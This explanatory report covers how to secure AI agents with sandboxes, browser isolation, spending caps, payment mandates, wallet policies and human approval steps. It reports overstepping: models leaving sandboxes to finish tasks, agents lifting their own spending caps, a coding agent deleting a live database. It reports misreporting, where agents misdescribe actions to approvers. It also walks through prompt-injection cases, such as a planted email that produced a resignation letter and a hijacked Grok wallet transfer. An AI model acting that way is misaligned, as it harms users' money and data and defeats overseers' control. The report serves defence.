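Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in its internal use. There are fewer prompts because the agent can run commands within the sandbox's limits without asking about each one.

Anthropic's figure measures how much the sandbox reduced interruptions. It doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped or how much harm a successful one could still do. A developer could eliminate prompts by turning them off and using no sandbox at all. The figure also comes from one company's staff, and a team whose work requires many different websites would probably see a smaller drop. Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. This also measures interruptions, and it isn't comparable with Anthropic's figure because the products and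 users differ. Fewer prompts might improve security if people tire of them less and read the remaining ones more carefully, but neither figure measures this.

### Browser agents

A browser agent can do serious harm without accessing any files on the user's computer. Browsers keep people logged in to websites by storing cookies, small pieces of data that a site accepts as proof of who the user is. An agent in the same browser can therefore act as the user in their mailbox, bank and online shops. An allowlist does little to prevent this if the agent needs those sites for its work.

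OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one of the company's own tests of Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. A user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email in the mailbox and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against such attacks.

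The simplest protection is to keep the agent logged out. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* describes a logged-out mode in which the agent ignored existing cookies and could not use any account without specific approval. OpenAI recommended this mode for every task that didn't need an account. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working, but the advice applies to any browser agent. A logged-out agent can compare suppliers' prices for the small firm but can't order from the firm's shop account.

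For tasks that need an account, the deployer can give the agent a separate browser profile with its own cookies. The firm could log that profile in to the online shop and nothing else. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser that works this way, separate from the user's Chrome profile. By default, ChatGPT asks before using a new site.

The separation weakens with each account the user adds. According to OpenAI's *In-app browser*, in May 2026 the browser inside the Codex app did not support logging in, but the built-in browser described in July does. OpenAI also offers an extension that lets Codex use the developer's normal Chrome, including its logged-in accounts. By default, the extension asks the user to approve each new site, but users can turn these requests off. In *Codex Chrome extension*, OpenAI recommends trying the in-app browser first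 for public pages.

Separate profiles limit which accounts the agent can use, but the agent can still move data between those accounts. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but an agent can read from one site and type into the other. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a restriction called Agent Origin Sets. For each task, Chrome keeps one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A separate check determines which sites the task needs. It receives no web page content, so text planted on a page can't influence it directly.

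Suppose a user asks the agent to find a recipe and put the ingredients in a supermarket basket. The recipe site goes on the read-only list, and the supermarket's site goes on the read-write list. If the recipe contains planted instructions to open the user's mailbox, the check should block that action, because the task doesn't involve mail. The instructions could still make the agent put the wrong items in the basket.

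The browser enforces the lists, but a model helps decide which sites belong on them, and the model can make mistakes. The first version in Chrome was simpler than the full design and tracked only the sites where the agent may act. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) presented the restriction to relevant sites as one of three main protections for agents in Chrome. The restriction helps least when a single site contains both strangers' text and valuable actions. A mailbox contains both, so no list of sites would have prevented the resignation letter.

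### Settings, software flaws and remote services

Many sandbox failures come from their settings. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for instance because a component is missing, the agent runs commands without it by default. When a command fails inside a sandbox, some agents offer to run it again outside. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of sandboxes that blocked legitimate work or exposed too much to the agent. Repeated offers to bypass the sandbox led some users to turn it off.

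Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 16 of 21 agent products let users set boundaries, such as permitted folders or network addresses. Like an agent's scopes, these boundaries tend to widen over time, with each click on "always allow". Wang and colleagues cite a July 2025 case in which a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database. The sandbox had given the agent write access to live systems during development work.

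The sandbox's own software can also have flaws. Anthropic found that established components such as gVisor held up, while the weak part in the upload case was a proxy it had written itself. It also fixed three flaws that let a downloaded project run code in Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Such flaws matter even without an attacker, since Anthropic has seen its models leave a sandbox just to finish a task. This gives deployers reason to choose widely used components over home-made ones and to install updates promptly. A vendor's sandbox is often hard to judge from outside. Willison (2026) complained that vendors rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, and praised Anthropic's account as an exception.

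Even a flawless sandbox protects only the computer the agent runs on, not the remote services the agent is allowed to use. If the agent's credential for a customer database permits deletion, it can delete every record without leaving the sandbox. An agent with access to the firm's shop account can still spend up to the card's limit, and the proxy won't block the purchases because they look like ordinary traffic to an approved site.

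## Setting a spending cap

A spending cap limits how much a hijacked agent can spend, even at an approved shop, where a sandbox can't stop it from overspending. Whoever enforces the cap only has to compare amounts and doesn't need to tell good purchases from bad ones.

The card issuer, wallet provider or billing system has to enforce the cap. If the agent's prompt merely tells it to spend at most $100 a day, text planted by an attacker can persuade the model to ignore that instruction, and the model can also break it by accident. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* describes an agent whose maker gave it a wallet and told it to make no mistakes. Within days, the agent had given away tokens worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

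A cap enforced by a counter in the agent's payment tool is safer than one written in its prompt, because persuading the model doesn't change the counter. But if the agent has a shell, it may find the card number and pay without using the tool. The card issuer sees every payment, however the agent makes it, so it can apply the cap to all of them. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, reports that several large American banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup, let outside agents read customers' accounts but block them from moving any money, which amounts to a cap of zero.

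### One card payment from start to finish

Suppose the small firm's assistant orders $80 of printer paper with a card that has a daily cap of $100.

1. The assistant enters the card details at the shop's checkout. The shop's payment processor asks the card issuer, through the card network, to authorise $80.
2. The issuer checks that the card is active, that the account has enough money or credit, and that the day's spending would stay within $100. If any check fails, it declines the payment.
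3. If every check passes, the issuer approves the payment and sets $80 aside.
4. The shop captures the payment, meaning that it claims the money.
5. The issuer pays the shop's bank through the network. This last step is settlement.

The cap applies only at step 2. According to *Issuing transactions*, the payments firm Stripe's documentation for companies that issue cards through it, capture normally happens within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days. Spending controls and the card's status have no effect at capture. Freezing a card therefore stops new payments but not those the issuer has already approved, so charges from the weekend can still arrive after the firm freezes the card on Monday morning.

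The final amount can also exceed the authorised one. Airwallex's *Handle Overcaptures* explains that card scheme rules let taxis and restaurants charge up to 20% more than the issuer approved, and that Airwallex, another card provider, has to honour these charges. A firm can block those categories if its agent has no reason to pay for taxis or meals.

An agent can also overshoot its cap by making payments in quick succession, because Stripe adds up a card's spending on a best-effort basis, with a delay of up to 30 seconds. If an agent sends ten $50 payments within a few seconds, the issuer might approve more than two of them under a $100 cap. A low cap on each payment reduces how much an agent can spend in such a burst.

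### How much a hijacked agent can spend

Three things limit the total, and the lowest one decides it:

- the balance or credit available
- the cap for each period × the number of periods the attack touches
- the cap on each payment × the number of payments before someone stops the card

Suppose an attacker hijacks the assistant and nobody notices for 12 hours. The card allows $50 a payment, and the assistant can make 20 payments an hour. That comes to 240 payments, or $12,000, so a cap on each payment does little by itself. With a daily cap of $100, the issuer approves two payments and declines the rest. If the attack spans midnight, the cap resets and the assistant can spend $200 in total.

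A daily limit may not reset when the deployer expects. Stripe's daily limits reset at midnight UTC, which is seven in the evening in New York in winter. Between six on Friday evening and nine on Monday morning, when nobody checks the firm's assistant, the limit resets three times, so the assistant can spend four daily allowances.

| Limits on the card | 12 hours within one day | 12 hours across midnight | Whole weekend (63 hours) |
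|---|---|---|---|
| $50 a payment | $12,000 | $12,000 | $63,000 |
| $50 a payment and a $10,000 credit limit | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $50 a payment and $100 a day | $100 | $200 | $400 |
| $50 a payment, $100 a day and a $300 prepaid balance | $100 | $200 | $300 |

Weekly and monthly caps have the same weakness at the end of each week or month. A prepaid balance doesn't, unless it is set to top up automatically.

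### Choosing the number

A deployer can start from what the agent usually buys. Suppose the firm's assistant made 40 purchases in the past three months. Two were printers at $400 each, and the other 38 cost less than $50 each and came to about $120 a week. Apart from the printers, the most it spent in one day was $85.

A card that allowed all these purchases would need a daily cap of at least $400, though only two purchases a quarter require a cap that high. A hijacked assistant could then take $400 a day. A better cap is $50 a payment and $100 a day, with an employee buying the printers.

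The firm should then compare the worst case with what it can afford to lose. If the owner would accept a loss of up to $300, the $400 that an attacker could take over a weekend is too much. A daily cap of $75 would reduce the possible loss to $300, but it would also block some purchases on the busiest ordinary day. The firm could instead keep the $100 cap and pay from a prepaid balance of $300, which covers two and a half weeks of ordinary purchases, though someone has to remember to top it up.

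A spending cap isn't enough when an agent's normal spending is more than the firm can afford to lose. If an agent ordinarily buys $5,000 of stock a day and the firm can't afford to lose $5,000, a cap low enough to be safe would block normal purchases. The firm then has to restrict which sellers the agent can pay, or have a person approve the purchases.

Providers' defaults differ widely. Stripe limits a new card to $500 a day unless its creator sets a limit. It also limits each authorisation to $10,000. Circle, which issues USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar, limits its agent wallets to 100 USDC a month by default. Over a 30-day month, Stripe's default allows $15,000, 150 times as much. Circle's default is a sensible starting point for an agent that buys small amounts of data. Stripe's cards serve many kinds of business, and few deployers should keep its default for an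 agent.

In October, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced Agent Profiles, a version for shoppers. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reported that Walmart planned to launch it within a month. Customers would register each AI assistant as a separate profile in their account. They could approve every purchase or let the assistant buy on its own up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. They could delete the profile at any time.

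Those amounts are close to the ones in the example above, but a customer needs to know what period the limit covers. A limit of $100 for each purchase is far weaker than $100 a month. The limit also applies only to purchases at Walmart, so an assistant that holds the customer's card number needs a cap from the card issuer too.

### Ways to pay with a built-in limit

A firm can often avoid giving an agent its main card. The alternatives differ in what they restrict and what they leave open.

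| Method | What it limits | What a hijacked agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Single-use virtual card | One payment, up to a set amount | Waste that payment |
| Prepaid balance | Total spending until someone adds money | Spend the whole balance |
| Merchant or category lock | Where the card works | Buy the wrong things there |
| Payment token tied to one seller | The seller, and often the amount and expiry date | Overpay that seller |
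| AP2 mandate | Whatever conditions the user has signed | Make any purchase that meets the conditions |
| Agent wallet with a spending policy | Transfers of certain tokens, and who can receive them | Spend up to the cap, and move tokens the policy doesn't count |

A virtual card is a separate card number linked to the firm's account. The issuer can set it to stop working after one payment, which suits occasional purchases. But if the agent can keep requesting new cards, single-use cards don't limit its total spending, so the firm also needs a cap on the account behind them. Cross reports that the payments processor FIS recommends giving agents that buy regularly a dedicated virtual card with a spending limit, a list of permitted merchants and an expiry date.

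A merchant lock restricts the card to named sellers, and a category lock restricts it to a type of business, such as office supplies. The category applies to the shop rather than the goods, so a hijacked agent may still be able to buy gift cards there, which are easy to pass on. Locking the card to an online marketplace gives less protection than it appears to, because the attacker may be one of the sellers.

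A payment token replaces the card number in a transaction. If its issuer has tied it to one seller, a thief who copies it can't use it anywhere else. But a hijacked agent can still use it at that seller while the token is valid.

### AP2 mandates

With an ordinary card payment, the issuer can see the amount and the merchant, but not what the user asked the agent to buy. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025, adds that information through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what someone has authorised.

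In AP2, a checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the company that holds the user's payment details, the payment networks and the merchant's payment processor. Either can be open, stating conditions, or closed, authorising one specific purchase.

A user who is present sees the final checkout and approves it directly. A user who is away can authorise purchases in advance:

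1. The user signs open mandates. They might allow printer paper from either of two shops, at up to $50 a purchase and $100 in total, until the end of the month.
2. The mandates include the agent's public key, so that others can check that this agent is the one using them.
3. The agent chooses the paper, and the shop signs the terms of the sale.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that exact purchase and amount.
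5. The merchant and the payment companies check the closed mandates. The payment processor then accepts or rejects the payment and returns a signed receipt.

According to Eco, a stablecoin company, the conditions that version 0.2 of AP2 supports include permitted merchants, items, payees and payment methods, a range of amounts and dates, a budget, and rules on how often the agent can buy. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for orders between agents and shops, requires the checkout mandate to contain the shop's signed terms, so the signatures won't match if an agent changes the price after the shop has agreed to it.

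If an attacker hijacks the agent in this example and tells it to buy a $500 laptop, the purchase should fail because it doesn't meet the user's conditions. Broader conditions give less protection. A mandate for "office supplies, up to $500" would probably allow whatever supplies the attacker chose within that limit.

Budgets are harder to enforce than limits on one payment. To check that a payment is under $50, a company needs only the mandates in front of it. To enforce a total of $100, it has to know what the agent has already spent under the same mandate, perhaps at another shop. Farigate, which sells software for checking agents' payments, says in its documentation that its product records budgets and recurrence rules but doesn't yet enforce them across payments. If no other company in the chain keeps a running total either, an agent could keep making $50 payments after spending its $100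 budget. A deployer should keep an ordinary issuer's cap in place unless the provider can show that it tracks total spending.

### Agent wallets

An agent wallet holds digital tokens and pays by recording transfers on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Circle splits the key that authorises transfers into two shares and gives neither to the agent. As with a credential broker, a hijacked agent can request a transfer but can't steal the key.

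Owners can limit how much an agent spends per transfer, day, week and month. They can also list the recipients it may pay and the contracts (programs on the blockchain) it may call. Circle rejects any request that breaks these rules. It recommends combining a limit for all supported blockchains with a contract allowlist on each one the agent uses.

The caps in these policies count only USDC and EURC, a similar token for euros, although the wallet can hold many others. An agent could give away $10,000 of another token without reaching its cap. It is safer to keep only USDC and EURC in the wallet, or to restrict who can receive the other tokens.

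Permissions granted before the cap was set are another gap. On many blockchains, an owner can grant someone an allowance, which is a standing right to take tokens from the wallet. Circle counts a new allowance in USDC or EURC against the cap at its full amount, but its policies don't cancel old ones. Whoever holds an old allowance can use it outside Circle's system, without any check. Before handing a wallet to an agent, the owner should cancel old allowances or create a new wallet.

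Circle confirms each policy change with a code sent by email. If the agent can read that mailbox, an attacker who hijacks the agent might use the code to raise its cap. Password-reset messages from a card issuer carry the same risk. Any change to a cap should go through an account that a person controls and the agent can't reach.

### Two wallet losses

Two incidents in 2026 show the damage possible without such rules. The first involved Bankr, a service that transfers cryptocurrency when instructed to in posts on X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of xAI's chatbot, Grok. Anyone who could get Grok to post the right instruction could therefore spend from Grok's wallet.

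In May an attacker stole tokens from Grok's crypto wallet, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The attacker first gave the wallet a membership token that switched on its full transfer functions. A disguised message then led Grok to issue a transfer instruction, and Bankr sent the attacker three billion DRB tokens. BeInCrypto put the loss at roughly $150,000, although it also valued the tokens at nearly $174,000 at the time of the transfer. Bankr said that about 80% of the money later came back.

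A list of approved recipients would have stopped this transfer, because nobody would have put the attacker's address on it. A daily cap of $100 that counted DRB would have limited the loss to $100. An earlier version of Bankr ignored replies from Grok to prevent this kind of attack, but its developers dropped the safeguard when they rewrote the software. Bankr has since added a stricter block and let users turn off transfers triggered by replies on X.

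The second loss was reported as an error, not an attack. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had created an agent called Lobstar Wilde and given it a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers then launched a cryptocurrency named after Lobstar Wilde and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sending them to people who asked for money on X.

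*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the agent's maker, writing as pashpashpash, describes what went wrong in February. The agent's session crashed, and the new session had no memory of the tokens the strangers had given it. Someone then asked for about $320 for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent bought about $300 of tokens, saw 52 million in its balance, and assumed it had just bought them all. It sent them all, worth roughly $450,000. Pash at first suspected prompt injection but concluded that no exploit was involved.

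A list of approved recipients would not have helped here, because the agent was supposed to give tokens to strangers. A cap of 100,000 tokens per transfer would have allowed the usual gifts, since $300 bought about 35,000 tokens at the time, and blocked the transfer of 52 million. A cap in dollars would also have worked, but the wallet provider would have needed a reliable price for the token. SolanaFloor reports that the recipient sold all the tokens within about 15 minutes for only around $40,000.

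In both cases, outsiders had increased the amount the agent could lose. A stranger's gift enabled Grok's transfers, and gifts from other strangers turned a $50,000 experiment into a $450,000 loss. A wallet's balance reliably limits losses only if nobody else can add to it, so a wallet that accepts deposits from strangers also needs a cap on transfers. Neither loss would have counted towards caps like Circle's, because the tokens were neither USDC nor EURC.

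### Repeat charges and inflated prices

A dishonest seller can take an agent's money without the agent exceeding any cap. In November 2026, *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu) tested how well agents resist such sellers. It gave 12 models a small budget for buying financial data and ran each model on the same 80 tasks. The sellers were simulated, but the agents paid in real USDC. Some sellers asked for payment twice, quoted more than their listed price or delivered the wrong data.

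At least one of these tricks worked on nine of the 12 models. Of the 141 successful scams, 112 were repeat charges or charges above the list price.

| Trick | Times agents met it | Times it worked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for payment again | 108 | 52 | 48.1% |
| Quoting more than the listed price | 343 | 60 | 17.5% |

A spending cap doesn't help when the payment an agent is tricked into making fits within its budget. In one task, two Claude models each had a budget of $0.024 and had already made 12 purchases at $0.001 each. A seller then asked to be paid again for a filing the agent had already bought. Opus 5.5 refused and bought the filing from another seller for $0.010, bringing its total to $0.022. Sonnet 5.5 fell for the trick and paid the first seller again, yet its total was lower, at $0.013, and both models stayed within budget.

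Across the whole test, Sonnet 5.5 passed every task about working within a budget, but only 26.9% of those with dishonest sellers. The best models, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, failed only one task each, and none of them made a payment or budget error. Chen and colleagues recommend basing a model's spending authority on its performance, and checking receipts and prices before each payment.

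Software outside the model can do both checks. It records the seller, item and order number for each payment. When the agent asks to pay, the software blocks the payment if the same order has already been paid for or if the quote is too high compared with the listed price. A cap alone would allow a second $0.001 payment for the same order if it fit within the budget, so the software needs the receipt to tell that the buyer has already paid.

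These checks have limits too. An office buys the same paper every month, so the software has to recognise a new order for the same item. If a seller raises its listed price, the software needs past prices or other sellers' prices for comparison. Neither check would catch a seller who charges the right price once but delivers the wrong data.

The benchmark is narrow, since Chen and colleagues ran each model only once on each task, with tiny sums. They also work for BlockRun, which runs the service that connected the agents to the models. The exact rates may not carry over to a firm buying office supplies, but the difference between staying within a budget and spending it well surely does.

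### Bills for computing

An agent also costs money to run. The provider charges for the text the model processes, and a cloud company charges for any machines the agent starts. A cap on the agent's purchases doesn't cover these bills if the firm pays them separately.

Besides the payment tasks, the benchmark had the 12 models answer 76 research questions using live data. The task budgets covered only the data. Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $0.0068 per question on data and $2.20 on running the model, more than 300 times as much.

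A hijacked agent could run up large bills by repeating a pointless task all night, or by starting machines to mine cryptocurrency for the attacker. A budget in the cloud company's settings may not prevent this, because in many cloud services it only sends an alert when the bill passes a chosen amount, and the machines keep running. The billing figures can also arrive hours after the use.

Suppose an agent starts 20 machines that cost $30 an hour each. They would use up a $500 budget in 50 minutes, and if nobody read the alert for 12 hours, the bill would reach $7,200. A quota of two machines at a time would limit the bill for those 12 hours to $720, because the cloud company would refuse to start a third.

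Other hard limits include prepaid credit without automatic top-ups, a limit on each access key beyond which the provider refuses requests, and a maximum number of steps per task. A hard limit on a shared account could also shut down the firm's website, so the agent should have its own account or project.

### Losses a cap doesn't prevent

An agent can waste money or make an unauthorised purchase without exceeding its spending limit. Umoh's *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* gives the example of an agent that books a non-refundable flight for the wrong date but stays within its budget. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes a company that has approved a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent accepts a cheaper quote from another supplier, it stays under the card's limit but makes a purchase the company didn't approve. A merchant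 lock would block the change of supplier, but not the booking for the wrong date.

A patient attacker can also stay under the cap. An agent with a $100 daily cap can send $100 to the attacker's shop every day, or $3,000 over 30 days, if nobody reads the statements. A monthly cap reduces this loss, and checking the statements regularly can end it.

Subscriptions can continue after the deployer switches off the agent, because the seller charges each renewal. A $15 monthly subscription looks harmless at first but costs $180 over a year. A single-use card declines the later charges, though the deployer may still owe the money under the terms its agent accepted.

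Caps also add up. If 30 employees each have an assistant with a $100 daily cap, one planted email that hijacks every assistant can cost the firm $3,000 in a day. Walmart's separate profiles raise the same issue for a household with several assistants. A firm can limit its total loss by putting a second cap on the account that funds all the cards.

The cap should be lower for transfers that nobody can reverse. A firm can sometimes dispute a card payment or get it refunded. A blockchain transfer has no card issuer to appeal to, so recovering the money may depend on the thief returning it, as it did with Grok's wallet. The owner should keep only what they could afford to lose in a crypto wallet that the agent can use.

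Even a well-chosen spending cap limits only one kind of harm. A $300 prepaid balance reduces the most the small firm could lose to purchases over a weekend from $10,000 to $300. It doesn't reduce the other possible losses the firm listed, such as those from leaked mail or false invoices.

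## Asking a person to confirm

Unlike a spending cap, a confirmation step can stop the small firm's assistant from sending a customer a false invoice. The software holds the action until a person approves it and cancels it if the person refuses. Wang and colleagues found such approvals in 15 of the 21 agent products they reviewed as of April 2026.

The software reliably stops and asks for confirmation, but a tired or misled person can still approve a harmful action. It therefore makes sense to set spending caps and narrow the agent's credentials first, and then ask a person to confirm actions whose harm those limits can't prevent.

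### Which actions to ask about

The system should ask a person to confirm any action that is expensive, can't be undone, reaches people outside the firm, or gives the agent more access.

| Kind of action | Ask the owner first | Let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Costly | Ordering a $400 printer | Ordering $40 of paper within the daily cap |
| Irreversible | Permanently deleting old mail | Moving mail to another folder |
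| Outward-facing | Sending a customer an invoice | Saving the invoice as a draft |
| Widening access | Raising the assistant's own spending cap | Reading mail it can already read |

Simple rules can pick out many of these actions. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It prompts a person to confirm when a payment exceeds a set amount, when a recipient is new, or when an action deletes something. It also adds up small actions and, by default, prompts again once the agent has taken more than five actions other than reading, or spent more than $200, within ten minutes.

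Software outside the agent has to trigger requests for confirmation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to do so when instructions were ambiguous. Software can recognise a live system by its address and hold the change for approval. But only the agent can tell when it finds an instruction ambiguous, and a hijacked agent may never mention it, so its questions about the task are useful but don't serve as a security limit.

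The rules should also describe results rather than tools. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, reports that agents look for another way to finish a task after a refusal. A rule that holds every outgoing payment still works if the agent switches to a different payment tool.

Someone then has to work out which tools can produce which results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model do this from each tool's name and description. If a rule had blocked one kind of action completely, the model's sorting would have let through 14% of the tools of that kind and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. A firm with a dozen tools can sort them by hand.

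No list of risky actions will suit everyone. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 actions by a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers may differ more or less, but a deployer has to choose a level of caution either way. The list can be shorter if a sandbox confines the agent's work or a delay gives people time to cancel an action.

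### What the request should show

Suppose a forged invoice has fooled the assistant. If the assistant writes its own request, the owner might read "Pay this month's paper invoice" and approve it. Trusted software can instead build the request from the payment itself:

| Detail | What the owner sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Bank transfer |
| Amount | $1,840 |
| Recipient | Account ending 4471, which the firm has never paid before |
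| Source of the account number | An email attachment that arrived today |
| Can the firm undo it? | Not reliably, once the bank has sent the money |

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests including the last line, because permission requests rarely distinguish actions that people can reverse from those they can't.

Kodathala and colleagues show the agent's own explanation in a separate box and label it untrusted, but it may be better to leave the explanation out. They simulated an approver who believes whatever the agent writes. In a test where the agent misdescribed its actions, 54% of attacks got past this approver when the explanation was shown, even with the accurate details on the same screen, compared with 5% when it was left out.

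A request for approval can be accurate and still omit what makes the action harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the approver can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

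Hossain and colleagues designed a confirmation request that repeats the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, states the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps, and links to the evidence. In the example, the approver would see that the attachment contains material from the full invoice data. The information comes from a record kept by software outside the agent.

Eighty volunteers, divided into four groups of 20, tested the design. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

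| What the request showed | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the last design reduced bad approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval ranged from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

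Even with the best design, people approved about a quarter of the bad requests. They may approve more in real use, because half of the requests in this experiment were bad, whereas an office worker might see hundreds of legitimate ones before a bad one. The consequence shown to the approver also has to be correct. In a separate test, the software that tracks earlier steps detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so the approver would never have seen some of them.

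These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a confirmation step saves. In the earlier example, a firm expected to lose $2,000 a year to attacks. If its approver let through 24.2% of the bad requests, the expected loss would fall to about $480 a year, though each successful attack would still cost $10,000.

### Two requirements for an approval

Kodathala and colleagues compare an approval to the second step of a secure login, such as a code on a phone. The code helps because someone who steals the password doesn't also have the phone. An approval protects against a hijacked agent for the same reason, but only if it meets two requirements:

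1. It comes through a channel that the agent can't use.
2. It covers one exact action, and that is the action the software then carries out.

A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat doesn't meet the first requirement, because the agent can write there too. Permission for a whole session doesn't meet the second, because it doesn't specify an action.

Dynamic linking, part of European payment rules, offers a model for the second requirement. As Kodathala and colleagues summarise the rules, the code that authorises a remote payment must be linked to its amount and payee. The payer must see both, and the code stops working if either changes. If the owner approves a payment of $240 to a paper supplier, the same code can't authorise $2,400 to that supplier or $240 to anyone else.

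A person's approval of an agent's action needs to cover every detail that matters. For an email, these include the text, the attachments and every recipient. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who sometimes overlooks details. When the request showed only the payee and amount, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% when it showed everything.

Their gateway applies dynamic linking to any action:

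1. The agent asks the gateway to make a payment and receives only a reference number.
2. The gateway stores the payment's details and calculates a fingerprint from them. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if any detail changes.
3. The owner's phone gets the request directly from the gateway and displays it.
4. If the owner approves, the phone signs the fingerprint with a key that the agent doesn't have.
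5. The gateway checks the signature and makes the stored payment once. If the agent has since sent different details, the gateway refuses them.

In their simulations, this design stopped every attempt to change an action after approval or to use an approval twice. When approvals covered a whole session instead, every such attempt worked. A deployer can't assume that an agent framework provides this protection. Kodathala and colleagues checked ten frameworks and could test the link between approval and action in eight. In four of those, the action that ran could differ from the one the person approved.

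### Who may raise a limit

A request to raise the agent's own limit needs the most protection, because one mistaken approval weakens the limit for every later action. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) reported in October that some agents could lift their own spending caps when they had access to the approval channel. A named person should approve changes to spending caps, new payees and wider credential scopes, using an account and device that the agent can't reach.

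Breckenridge and colleagues also prove that secure approval requires a trusted device outside the agent's control. If everything the owner sends to the bank passes through a computer that the agent controls, the bank can't distinguish the owner's approval from a copy made by the agent. Their prototype uses a phone or a hardware wallet (a small device that stores keys for digital money) as the trusted device. Some users, especially tired ones, may prefer to let the agent approve its own requests, so the design requires a physical action, such as pressing a button.

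The experiments by Kodathala and colleagues give less support for a second device. A trusted confirmation window on the agent's own computer did as well as a phone in nearly every test. But the simulated attacker controlled only the agent, not the computer's display, so the phone had no chance to do better. The experiments therefore don't cover an agent that has taken over the computer, which is the case the proof addresses.

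For the small firm, asking for confirmation on a phone is worth the trouble for new payees and changes to limits. A confirmation window on the office computer is probably enough for customer emails, provided the agent runs in a sandbox and can't click on the window.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many requests stop reading them. Wang and colleagues note that one routine coding task can produce dozens, each interrupting the developer's work. Users can respond by approving everything or turning the requests off.

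The 290 reports of file misuse collected by Zhong and colleagues include both problems. In 80 reports, the agent acted under automatic approval. In 31, the request contained too little information for the user to make a decision. For example, a request to run a set-up script may include the script's name but not what it will change. Some reports fall into both groups. Reports of misuse can't show how often approvals fail in ordinary use.

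The survey by Wu and colleagues gives a better idea of ordinary habits. Of the developers surveyed, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Among them, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

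Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show what caused the gap, but it gives little reason to expect that a warning email to staff would fix approval fatigue.

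Repeated approvals are also a poor measure of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that they may come from habit, fatigue or deadline pressure. A product that stops asking about an action after the user has approved it 20 times may be relying on approvals the user gave without thinking.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse over time because people who supervise automation lose the skills they need to do so. They recommend that organisations rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue, and give them regular practice at the work itself. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation and AI use, so it is less clear how quickly this happens to people who approve agents' actions.

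### Asking about less

If attention runs out, asking about everything can be less safe than asking selectively. Turan made this argument in June 2026 with a simple model. The reviewer catches every harmful action in the first 25 requests. After that,

chance of catching a harmful action = 1 − 0.02 × (number of requests so far − 25)

and the chance never falls below 0.2. By the 45th request it is 60%, and from the 65th onwards it is 20%.

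Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day and the firm's rules select some of them for the owner to review. Suppose also that any harmful action is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of review requests. The numbers in the second column below are invented, and the rest follow from Turan's formula.

| Requests to the owner | Share of harmful actions the rules select | Share of those the owner catches | Harmful actions that go ahead |
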